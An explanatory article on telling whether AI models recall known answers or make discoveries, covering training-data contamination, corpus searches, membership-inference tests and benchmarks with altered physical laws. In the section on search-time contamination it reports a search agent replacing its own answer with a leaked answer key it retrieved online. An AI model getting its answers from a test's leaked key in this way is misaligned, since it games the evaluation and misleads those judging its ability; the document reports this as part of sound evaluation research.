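# Telling recall from discovery: how to judge whether an AI model extends a field or reproduces what is known

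## Recall, recombination and discovery: what has to be told apart

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can reach a correct answer to an expert's question in several ways. The answer may have been in its training text. The model may have combined known results into one that nobody had stated, or it may have produced an idea that was new to the field. Telling recall from discovery means working out which of these happened, and you often can't tell from the answer alone. Mathematicians need to know so they can credit the right people. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will do on an unanswered question also needs to know.

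As of December 2026, AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One is the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's model Claude, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Success is still patchy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures from the collected problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with 300 dollars of computing for each. The best model settled two, and the other four settled none.

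### How an answer gets into a model

Developers train a language model, which is a neural network, on text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

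Models store the approximate wording of some frequently repeated passages in their internal numbers, because this helps predict those passages, but a finished model has no file of the text to consult. Given the opening lines of a famous proof, a model can often complete it. With rarer material, it may retain the trick that makes a proof work but lose the wording. Developers usually later train the model on problems with known answers, and those problems and their solutions can also leave traces.

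A model's training data is everything that goes in at either stage. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered it. Contamination usually means that a test problem's solution, or something close to it, is in the training data or in a source the model can look up. Lookup matters because many models can now use a search engine or a library. Adamczewski and Bloom cut their models off from the internet but gave them 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

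A training cutoff can guarantee that a model has not seen an answer. Nobody knew a proof of any of those 68 conjectures in August 2026, so a model with an earlier cutoff cannot have learned one. Once someone publishes a solution, though, later models can be trained on it, and a model that then answers the question correctly may only be recalling it.

A cutoff also doesn't protect against solutions that everyone has overlooked, or against near-copies of a problem under another name. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. The agent found a simple and correct counterexample for problem 397. The problem later turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and problems of that kind are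 likely to be in the training data of a model trained for mathematics.

### From copying to a new idea

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026) listed what people who announce AI results often leave out, including the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human help and "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". The word "degree" implies a scale, whereas people who design AI tests mostly ask only whether a problem is contaminated. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such a scale in a footnote. At one end, the solution is already in the literature, and hence in the training data, and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies existing theorems and methods, alone or in new combinations, and the result can count as real mathematical research.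 They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies.

Some solutions to Erdős problems fall between recall and discovery. A model that has no solution to copy may adapt the proof of a neighbouring problem. Feng and colleagues report that nobody had previously published the solutions that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro gave to problems 401, 728 and 729, but that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones and appear inspired by the work of the mathematician Carl Pomerance. For problem 652, the Google agent reduced the question directly to published results that nobody had combined before, which left little work to do.

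Problem 1051 is further from recall. The reviewers could not point to any single earlier proof that resembles the agent's argument. The argument still relies on the classical move of passing to the tail of an infinite series and applying a known criterion of Kurt Mahler's. Feng and colleagues call the result "slightly non-trivial", which seems about right for a recombination of this kind.

Clear examples of wholly new ideas are harder to find, in people's work as well as in machines'. An OpenAI model refuted a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Physics World reported the company's claim that the model had brought unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. Algebraic number theory is an old subject, but its use on this problem was new. So even a celebrated result can be described as a recombination, though of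 very distant ideas, and there is no sharp line between such a recombination and a new idea.

Experts disagree about whether recombination counts as discovery. We can avoid most of this disagreement by calling a result a discovery if it is correct and the field did not already have it, even if it was built entirely from known ideas. How new its ideas are is a separate question.

### New to whom?

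Whether an idea is new also depends on whom it is new to. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a distinction that researchers on machine creativity now use. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, however many people had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody, so far as anyone knows, had it before. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote it first, so the image is not H-creative, but the girl still deserves credit for it. Boden adds that she deserves less if an adult had been talking around the topic with her and had slipped one of the key ideas into the conversation.

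A language model can be in the girl's position. Feng and colleagues' agent solved Erdős problem 1089, and human reviewers then found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper already answered it. Its authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. If that remark had never reached the model, directly or at second hand, the solution passes Boden's psychological test because it was new to the model, but fails her historical test because it had been in the literature for 45 years.

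The supposition is harder to check for a model than for a child who may have read *Macbeth*, because a leading model's training data includes a large part of everything ever put online, and outsiders seldom get to see it. Feng and colleagues went through the logs of the agent's reasoning and found no sign that it had taken its solution directly from the published one. But they could not rule out that the model had picked up the solution during training or through some intermediate source, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". The label of rediscovery covers any result that turns out to be in the literature already, whether or not the model remembered it.

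Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, argue that Boden's two senses are merging for language models, because the more a model absorbs, the fewer ideas are new to it but already known to humanity. They may be right about the trend. If so, rediscoveries become more suspect, because a solution in some forgotten paper is increasingly likely to have been in the training data.

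Albalak and colleagues study P-creativity, which is far easier to measure, and so does *CreativeBench* (2026), a test of machine creativity. Albalak and colleagues count a response as new when it is far from a reference set of model responses to the same prompt, so a passage that a model has memorised but hardly ever produces would count as new. This method is reasonable for studying variety in a model's output, but it cannot separate recall from discovery.

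Boden also notes that H-creativity is a special case of P-creativity, because an idea that nobody has had before is also new to whoever has it first. Open problems are attractive as a test for this reason. A model cannot have memorised a solution that did not exist when it was trained, although it may well have memorised most of the parts.

Which sense of discovery matters depends on what one wants to know. A mathematical journal has little reason to publish a solution that already appeared in 1981. Someone judging what a model can do should value a rediscovery as highly as a first discovery of the same difficulty, provided that the earlier solution was not in the model's training data or other inputs.

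### How much one solved problem shows

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model solves 90% of the problems whose solutions it has seen and 5% of the others. On a test of 1,000 problems, including 300 whose solutions it has seen, it solves 270 of those 300 and 35 of the other 700, or 305 in all. If we know only that the model solved a given problem, the probability that it had seen the solution is 270/305, or about 89%.

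Now let the model have seen only 2% of the test. It solves 18 of those 20 problems and 49 of the other 980, and the probability drops to 0.018/0.067, about 27%. If $s$ is the share of the test that the model has seen, the general rule is

$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{solved}) = \frac{0.9\,s}{0.9\,s + 0.05\,(1-s)}$$

which passes one half when $s$ is 1/19. With these solving rates, then, contamination of a little over 5% is enough to make a solved problem more likely seen than not. The headline score moves as well, from 6.7% to 30.5%, while the model's ability on unseen problems stays exactly where it was.

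Suspecting that a model recalled its solutions can be fair for a weak model but unfair for a stronger one on the same test. Suppose the success rate on unseen problems rises from 5% to 50%, while 30% of the test remains contaminated. The model now solves 350 of the 700 unseen problems, along with 270 of the contaminated ones, so the chance that it had seen a given solved problem falls to 270/620, or about 44%.

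A model that has seen a solution may not have used it. If the seen and unseen problems in the first version of the example are equally hard, the model would have solved about 15 of the 300 seen ones anyway. Similarly, a mathematician who skimmed a proof years ago can work it out afresh. The opposite error is also possible, because a problem counted as unseen may have a near twin in the training data, as problem 397 did. Outside an invented example, researchers have to estimate $s$ by searching the training data they can access or by looking for signs of memory in the model's behaviour.

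### Correct, already known, or new in its ideas

Announcements of AI results tend to conflate whether a result is correct, whether anyone already had it, and whether its ideas are new, although a yes to one of these questions does not answer the others.

Computers can now do much of the work of checking whether a mathematical proof is correct. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a core program called the kernel checks the proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. Proofs can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that have already passed this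 check.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the software, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. If it is written in Lean for the "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the faulty statement as well formed, though it would reject any purported proof of it. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because a correct proof of it shows nothing about the intended problem.

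Lean cannot establish whether a result was already known, so someone has to search the literature. Feng and colleagues found that the hardest step for the human experts was determining whether correct solutions had already been published. A single earlier paper is enough to show that a result was known, but no search can completely rule out that such a paper exists. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

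Whether the ideas are new takes longest to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famously difficult open problem may be solved by a small tweak of existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. A model can also find new arguments for a result that is already known. The best model in their study disproved one of the conjectures in six separate attempts, and on a first look the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments.

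The committee that reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, a long-open problem in mathematical physics, had to treat such questions one at a time. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. But the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish it, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found fault with how the submission credited the earlier work it relied on.

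The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far apart in time the answers can come. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and said they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas. A day after that, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft of a human-readable account, but it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proved none of them outright.

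## Checking whether the answer was in the training data

The most direct way to find out how much of a test a model has seen is to search its training text for the problems. Developers usually look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. If a training document and a test problem share, say, 13 consecutive tokens, the developer removes the document or flags the problem. Searching for short runs raises false alarms, because a phrase like "let n be a positive integer such that" occurs in thousands of unrelated problems. But a long run no longer matches if somebody changes a word in the middle.

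### Searching a trillion words

A training corpus can hold trillions of tokens, too many to scan for each query. The search tool infini-gram instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then much like looking up a word in a dictionary.

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, made this kind of search more tolerant. Their program represents each word by a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers, and it accepts phrases in which someone has swapped, inserted or dropped a word. They score a test problem by the share of its 10-token stretches that have a close match in the corpus:

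$$\eta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{softmatch}(s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all such stretches in the problem, and $\mathrm{softmatch}(s)$ is 1 if the corpus contains a phrase close enough to $s$ and 0 otherwise. They flag a problem when $\eta$ reaches 0.8. They checked 2,564 problems from seven benchmarks (public sets of test problems) against a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Exact matching flagged 338 problems, and the tolerant search added 36. They read those 36 and judged 29 to be real contamination.

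One of the 29 came from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The problem is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contained the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, immediately followed by the solution. A model that had learned from that page would still have to do the new arithmetic, so its answer would not quite be recall, but it would show very little mathematical ability.

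Test writers can put a canary string, a random sequence of characters that occurs nowhere else, in their files. Developers then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on a copy. But this only works if everyone who copies the file keeps the string. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that third parties had removed it from copies of two well-known tests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Nobody puts canary strings in journal articles, so the method is little use for research mathematics.

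### Duplicates in other words

Word matching works worst when a training example poses the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried to count these "semantic duplicates" in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They used all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the much larger first stage, about 260 gigabytes in all. They used an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, so that similar passages had similar vectors, and then looked for the passages closest to each test problem.

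Close passages are often not duplicates, so for two programming benchmarks an AI judge then read 100 of the closest passages per problem from each training dataset. The judge counted a passage as a duplicate if it set the same task or a more general one, or if it revealed the insight needed to solve the problem. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with their own hand labels for 190 pairs. The judge rarely flagged a passage wrongly, but it missed 30% of one kind of duplicate.

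Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the standard filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The 100% for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain many examples of that. The definition of a duplicate is also so broad that it would include a mathematician's application of a known general theorem to a special case.

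To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on the half with duplicates, and by just as much on the other half. Training on passages that were only similar to the puzzles made almost no difference. Scores on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but the model scored close to chance on those, so this is weak evidence about whether it had learned something more general.

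On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 points on the other half, while reworded duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points. The reworded duplicates also raised the score on a second programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than memorization.

The final experiment mixed duplicates of the MuSR puzzles into ordinary training data at a realistic rate. The team estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and it used the same rate for the puzzles. On puzzles that had no duplicates in the training data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. A search of the training data for those puzzles would have found nothing, even though training on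 similar puzzles had raised the score.

### Reading exposure from the model's probabilities

Outsiders can't run such a search on most leading models, but they can examine the models themselves. Training raises the probability a model assigns to text it has seen, so an unusually high probability may be a sign that the model was trained on that text. Tests based on this idea are called membership inference.

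Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed one of the best known, Min-K% Prob. Their reasoning is that an unseen passage tends to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a passage from the training data is less likely to. The tester runs the passage through the model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, keeps the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

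$$\text{Min-K\% Prob}(x) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{x_i \in \text{Min-K\%}(x)} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $E$ is the number of tokens kept. With k at 20, the value they chose, a ten-token sentence contributes its two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the score is about −5.8. If they are 0.05 and 0.1, it is about −2.6. The tester picks a threshold and declares any passage above it to have been in the training data.

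On Wikipedia articles about events, the method reached an average AUC of 0.72. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trial was flawed because the seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, so the two groups also differed in subject. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods, which never consult the model, did far better than published tests on the same texts.

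In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this flaw by matching seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They ran 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best test averaged an AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66. When they deliberately mismatched the texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

The tests worked best on curated mathematics exercises. Min-K% Prob averaged only 0.57 on the web pages, academic papers and code of the first training stage, which presumably contain most of the research mathematics a model is trained on. Mathematical prose is full of stock phrases, so a new proof in a conventional style might well score as if the model had seen it. These tests are not accurate enough to settle whether a model had seen a particular proof.

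### Hiding part of the question

A masking test needs only ordinary access to the model. The tester hides part of a test question and asks the model to restore it. It helps to hide a wrong answer option, because someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but not which wrong ones the examiner wrote.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When they hid a wrong option, the models restored it word for word in 14% of cases on average, and in 46% they produced text that shared at least half its words. When they hid one long word in the question itself, the models restored it 47% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar count a question as memorised if a model either reproduced at least half the words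 of the hidden option or restored the missing word, which gives a memorisation rate of 72.5%.

That figure is almost certainly too high, because it is based on a comparison with blind guessing from the whole vocabulary. A well-read person who had never seen the question could fill in many of the missing words from context. The word-for-word restorations of wrong options are better evidence, although anyone can guess an option like "none of the above". The same test on questions written after the models' training cutoffs would be a fairer baseline.

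DeepSeek-R1 never restored anything exactly, yet it had the most half matches, and Reddy M and Karmakar infer that it stores the exam in a compressed conceptual form. But on 100 other MMLU questions in their original wording it scored 29%, close to the 25% that guessing among four options would give. A fault in how the study read the model's answers seems a likelier explanation of these results, and one to check first.

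### Tracing memory inside an answer

A model can remember one step of a calculation and work out the next, so a verdict on the whole answer may be too coarse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, developed a method called STIM that gives each token in a chain of reasoning its own scores. It takes the model's 20 likeliest candidates for the token, $x_1$ to $x_{20}$, and looks up how often each of them follows the preceding words in the training corpus. The local score is

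$$\mathrm{STIM}_{\text{loc}}(x) = \rho\big(\{P(x_i \mid p)\},\ \{f([w; x_i])\}\big)$$

where $p$ is everything written so far, $w$ is the stretch of words just before the token, and $f$ is the number of times the corpus contains $w$ followed by $x_i$. The symbol $\rho$ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists put the candidates in the same order. A high score therefore means that the model prefers whatever is common in its training text. Two similar scores measure the pull of words in the question and of words earlier in the answer.

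In one example, a model had to count how often the fruit name "pitanga" occurred in a list. It went through the items one by one and then gave the wrong total, 5. The local score for that token was 0.81, and the phrase "appearing 5" is frequent in the corpus. Across the study's tasks, this kind of local memory was the strongest influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens. The method measures a correlation, so it can't prove that the frequent phrase caused the mistake. The score is even harder to interpret for correct tokens, since a continuation may be common because it is usually right.

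If the training corpus is open, researchers can also search it for the source of a finished answer. They enter a sentence from the model's proof into a tool like infini-gram or SoftMatcha 2, which finds passages with the same or similar wording, and then read those documents to see whether they contain the argument. SoftMatcha 2 can run most such searches on 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. But it compares texts word by word and can't match even "U.S." with "United States", so it would probably miss an argument that the model had reworded.

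### What a match shows, and what a failed search shows

Each of these methods can miss a known solution. A translation shares almost no words with the original, so word matching misses it. An embedding search might find it if the embedding model covers both languages. Reddy M and Karmakar name translations as a form of contamination but do not measure how common they are.

The same theorem can also be stated in another field's vocabulary. Hall's marriage theorem gives the condition for being able to pick a different representative from each of several sets. Graph theorists state it as a condition for pairing every point on one side of a two-sided network with its own neighbour on the other. The two statements may share no distinctive phrase, so connecting them takes someone who knows both fields or a very good search.

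When the training corpus is closed, researchers have to search a substitute. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for each MMLU question and flagged 13.8% of the questions because the top five results contained both the correct answer and a good part of the question's wording. A web search doesn't cover books or private collections that a developer may have used, and it can return pages that the developer never collected.

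So a failed search is weak evidence of discovery. A search for the wording of Erdős problem 1089 would probably have missed the 1981 remark that had already answered it. Even a perfect search of the training data could rule out only recall, since the model might still have rediscovered a known result.

Finding a match in the training data doesn't prove recall either. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test with its solutions. Models trained on up to about ten copies solved hardly any more problems than models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. The models had only memorised the text, since their scores collapsed when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Further training on fresh text weakened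 the effect of the copies.

Even one copy, though, made most of the models much better at predicting the text of the solutions. Exposure can therefore change a model's probabilities well before it changes any answers, and exposure that a statistical test detects may have had very little effect on the score. These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 344 million parameters. The larger ones gained more from the same number of copies, so it would be rash to assume that ten copies would be harmless for a leading model.

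### When the model looks up the answer

A model with web access can also find the solution during the test. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. They ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, and on two other tests. On about 3% of the exam's questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one it had found. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions dropped by about 15%.

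Their detector only looked for certain web addresses on one site, so it will have missed other leaks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also examined what was on the retrieved pages. They separate links to test-related sites, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that also contain the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, their main agent reached a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It scored 97.5% on questions where it had found the answer but no page with the question alone, and 84% on questions where it had seen only links to test-related sites. The leaked answers explain the whole difference only if those questions were no easier than the rest.

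Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 may not have needed leaked answers either when it took BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The company flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right.

Cutting off network access is the surest way to stop a model from looking up an answer, but it doesn't stop the model from recalling one from its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all search tools and gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question, and one model still answered 44.5% of them. Banning network access is also rather artificial for research problems, because mathematicians read the literature as they work.

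As a compromise, the model can search an offline snapshot, a fixed library like the collection of papers up to 2022 that Adamczewski and Bloom supplied for their Erdős conjectures. But a low score with a restricted library may understate what a model can do. When *LiveBrowseComp* gave models a library without the documents that supported the answers, their average success was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% with no search. Misleading documents evidently drew the models away from answers they could have given from memory.

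A dated search covers the live web except for pages newer than a chosen day. Han and colleagues set the cutoff one day before each test's release. Scores on two of the three tests were lower than with unrestricted search, as one would expect if later pages had leaked answers. The filter relies on the search company's recorded dates, and some pages have none.

*LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old. Without search, every model scored below 2%. Using recent facts works for news and sports results, but a mathematical problem posed last week isn't necessarily new.

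Whatever the restrictions, testers can keep the search logs and check them afterwards. *Agent2World* (2025), a study of agents that write simulations as code, compared everything its search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten tokens. This check would miss a reworded solution, as it does when applied to a training corpus.

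## Experiments in which a remembered answer does not help

No search can prove that an answer was absent from a model's training data, so some researchers design tests in which remembering the answer does not help. Some change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. Others keep the knowledge from the model by hiding the words that would trigger recall, trying to erase the knowledge from a finished model, or training a model only on text too old to contain it.

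### New numbers in old problems

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* that models did better on some versions of a problem than on others, although the reasoning was the same, and did worse when extra clauses made the problem a little harder. This kind of test detects a model that has stored the text of a problem together with its answer, but not one that has stored the method, because the method still works on the new versions.

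Sun and colleagues kept the original numbers and added irrelevant sentences, such as the length of somebody's sprints in a question about the price of a house. They tested several leading models of 2025. With twice as many irrelevant sentences as real ones, OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4% to 93.9% on GSM8K. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American competition for strong school students, o3 fell from 88.7% to 80.7%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86.7% to 81.3%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so o3's eight-point drop amounts to between two and three problems. Distraction explains losses of this size at least as well as reliance on remembered answers does.

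When Sun and colleagues deleted each problem's final sentence, which asks the question, the models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time. They take this as a sign of memorised templates, which may explain some of these answers. But the models may also have inferred the missing question from the rest of the problem. If a man buys a house for 80,000 dollars, spends 50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, most readers would guess that the question is about his profit.

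A stricter test changes a problem so that a model which recalls the old method gets the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues mention a version of the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, that was changed in this way. The same can be done in physics, because a programmer can make a simulator follow any law.

### A different law of gravity

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravity between them to a quarter. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, built simulations in which familiar laws are slightly off. One altered law reads

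$$F = \frac{G' m_1 m_2}{r^{1.5}}$$

so that doubling the distance leaves about 35% of the force. A model that writes down Newton's formula gets no credit, while one that measures the force at two distances can work out the exponent.

Zheng and colleagues represent each formula as a tree of operations and numbers, then change part of the tree, for example by turning a sum into a product or a square into a cube. The constant's units change so that the two sides of the equation stay consistent. Here $G'$ is in m$^{2.5}$ kg$^{-1}$ s$^{-2}$, while Newton's $G$ is in m$^3$ kg$^{-1}$ s$^{-2}$. They made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones. Some are close to the original, and others are several changes away.

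The model chooses values for the inputs, receives the output, and repeats this until it submits a formula. A submission is correct if it is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, whatever values it gives the constants. In the harder settings, the law is one part of a larger system, and the model sees only the system's final output, although the testers supply the other equations.

GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the laws overall. When the law stood alone, its distance from the original hardly mattered: GPT-5 recovered 90.3% of the closest laws and 87.5% of the furthest. Distance mattered more in the most complex systems, where it recovered 72.9% of the closest and 40.3% of the furthest. GPT-4.1, an earlier model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, recovered only 5.8% overall, even though it must have known the original laws, which are textbook material.

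An alteration has to change the law, not just its appearance. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench* to replace tests that use common equations, which models may have memorised. It has 128 problems with synthetic equations and 111 with known laws in an unfamiliar form. Zheng and colleagues object that a model can recall the original law behind a rewritten one. For instance, if the task is to find the distance between two bodies from their masses and the gravitational force between them, a model that remembers Newton's law only has to solve it for $r$. Synthetic equations avoid this problem, but they may not resemble anything in nature.

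### Which formulas the models already knew

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, collected 118 problems in six disciplines from current research instead of textbooks. Each problem had real data and at least one published formula. They tested what each of 14 models could write down from memory before showing it any data.

For every problem, a model received only a description of the quantity to predict and of the inputs, with their units and typical ranges, and wrote a formula five times. If at least three of the five had the same structure as the best published formula, Huang and colleagues counted the published formula as recalled. The variables, the exponents and the number of terms had to match, but the coefficients did not. GPT-4.1 compared the formulas, and on a sample of 135 it agreed with the majority of five human experts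 89% of the time.

All 14 models recalled 11 of the formulas, including the Gutenberg–Richter law for the frequency of earthquakes and the Beer–Lambert law for the absorption of light. No model recalled 46 of them, and some but not all models recalled the other 61. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the fewest, 15.3%. As a check, the team ran the same audit on AI Feynman, an older collection of textbook equations. GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of those, compared with 33.9% of the research formulas.

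A model that fails the audit may still know the formula, because the prompt asks for the most commonly cited form and the model may know a rarer one. One of the 46 unrecalled problems concerns how much carbon dioxide a solid takes up at a given pressure. In its first step, GPT-5.5 wrote down four standard formulas from the field and fitted each of them to the data. It went on to submit one of the four, the Tóth isotherm, and so beat the published reference by recalling known formulas and choosing sensibly among them.

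In the part of the study that uses real data, the models try to beat the best published formula on measurements they have not seen. For most problems the score is

$$S_N = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_{\text{sub}}}{m_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $m_{\text{sub}}$ is the error of the submitted formula and $m_{\text{ref}}$ that of the published one. Scores below 0 count as 0. Equal errors give 0.5, and half the error gives 0.75. On average, the models clearly beat the reference on 12% of the problems whose formula every model recalled and on 36% of those whose formula no model recalled. For GPT-6 the figures were 36%, which is 4 problems out of 11, and 59%.

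Famous formulas may simply be harder to beat, so these results don't show that memory holds the models back. GPT-5.5 recalled Somigliana's formula for how gravity changes with latitude and tied with it, but that formula is already exact for the idealised Earth it describes. On the efficiency of industrial chillers, where no model had recalled the reference formula, GPT-5.5 fitted a new form that scored 0.81. A better fit also isn't always better science. On a problem about neutrons captured by gold, Qwen3.7-Max got the best fit by adding a second resonance that the data do not contain.

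### The Beer–Lambert law with something added

Huang and colleagues also altered the published formulas. For each problem, several AI agents propose changes to a published formula. Automatic checks discard the proposals that fit the data badly or break scientific constraints, and an AI judge picks one of the survivors for its simplicity and physical plausibility. The team then fits the new law to the real data and builds a simulator around it. On an ordinary scale, the simulator returns

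$$y = F(x) + \alpha\, r(x)$$

where $F$ is the hidden law, $r(x)$ is a random draw from the errors that the law leaves in the real data near $x$, and $\alpha$ shrinks those errors if they would otherwise drown the law. A model starts with no data. It has 30 turns and can query the simulator in up to ten of them, with many measurements each time.

The Beer–Lambert law says how much light a solution absorbs:

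$$A = \varepsilon\, \ell\, c$$

The absorbance $A$ is proportional to the concentration $c$ and to the length $\ell$ of the light's path, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant of the dissolved substance. Huang and colleagues do not print their hidden version, so take an invented one, in which absorption levels off at high concentrations and the instrument adds a constant $b$:

$$A = \frac{\varepsilon\, \ell\, c}{1 + kc} + b$$

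An AI judge scores each submission on five levels, which would work out like this:

| Score | What the submission contains | With the invented law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or code that doesn't run | A formula without $c$ or $\ell$ |
| 0.25 | The right variables or trend | $A$ rises with $c$ in some way |
| 0.5 | The published formula | $\varepsilon \ell c$ |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of what the team added | $\varepsilon \ell c/(1+kc)$ |
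| 1 | The whole hidden law | $\varepsilon \ell c/(1+kc) + b$ |

If $k$ is 0.05, the levelling-off lowers the result by 1% at a concentration of 0.2 and by a third at a concentration of 10. A model that measures only dilute solutions will get an almost perfect straight line. This matches the remembered answer, so there is little in the data to prompt a test at higher concentrations.

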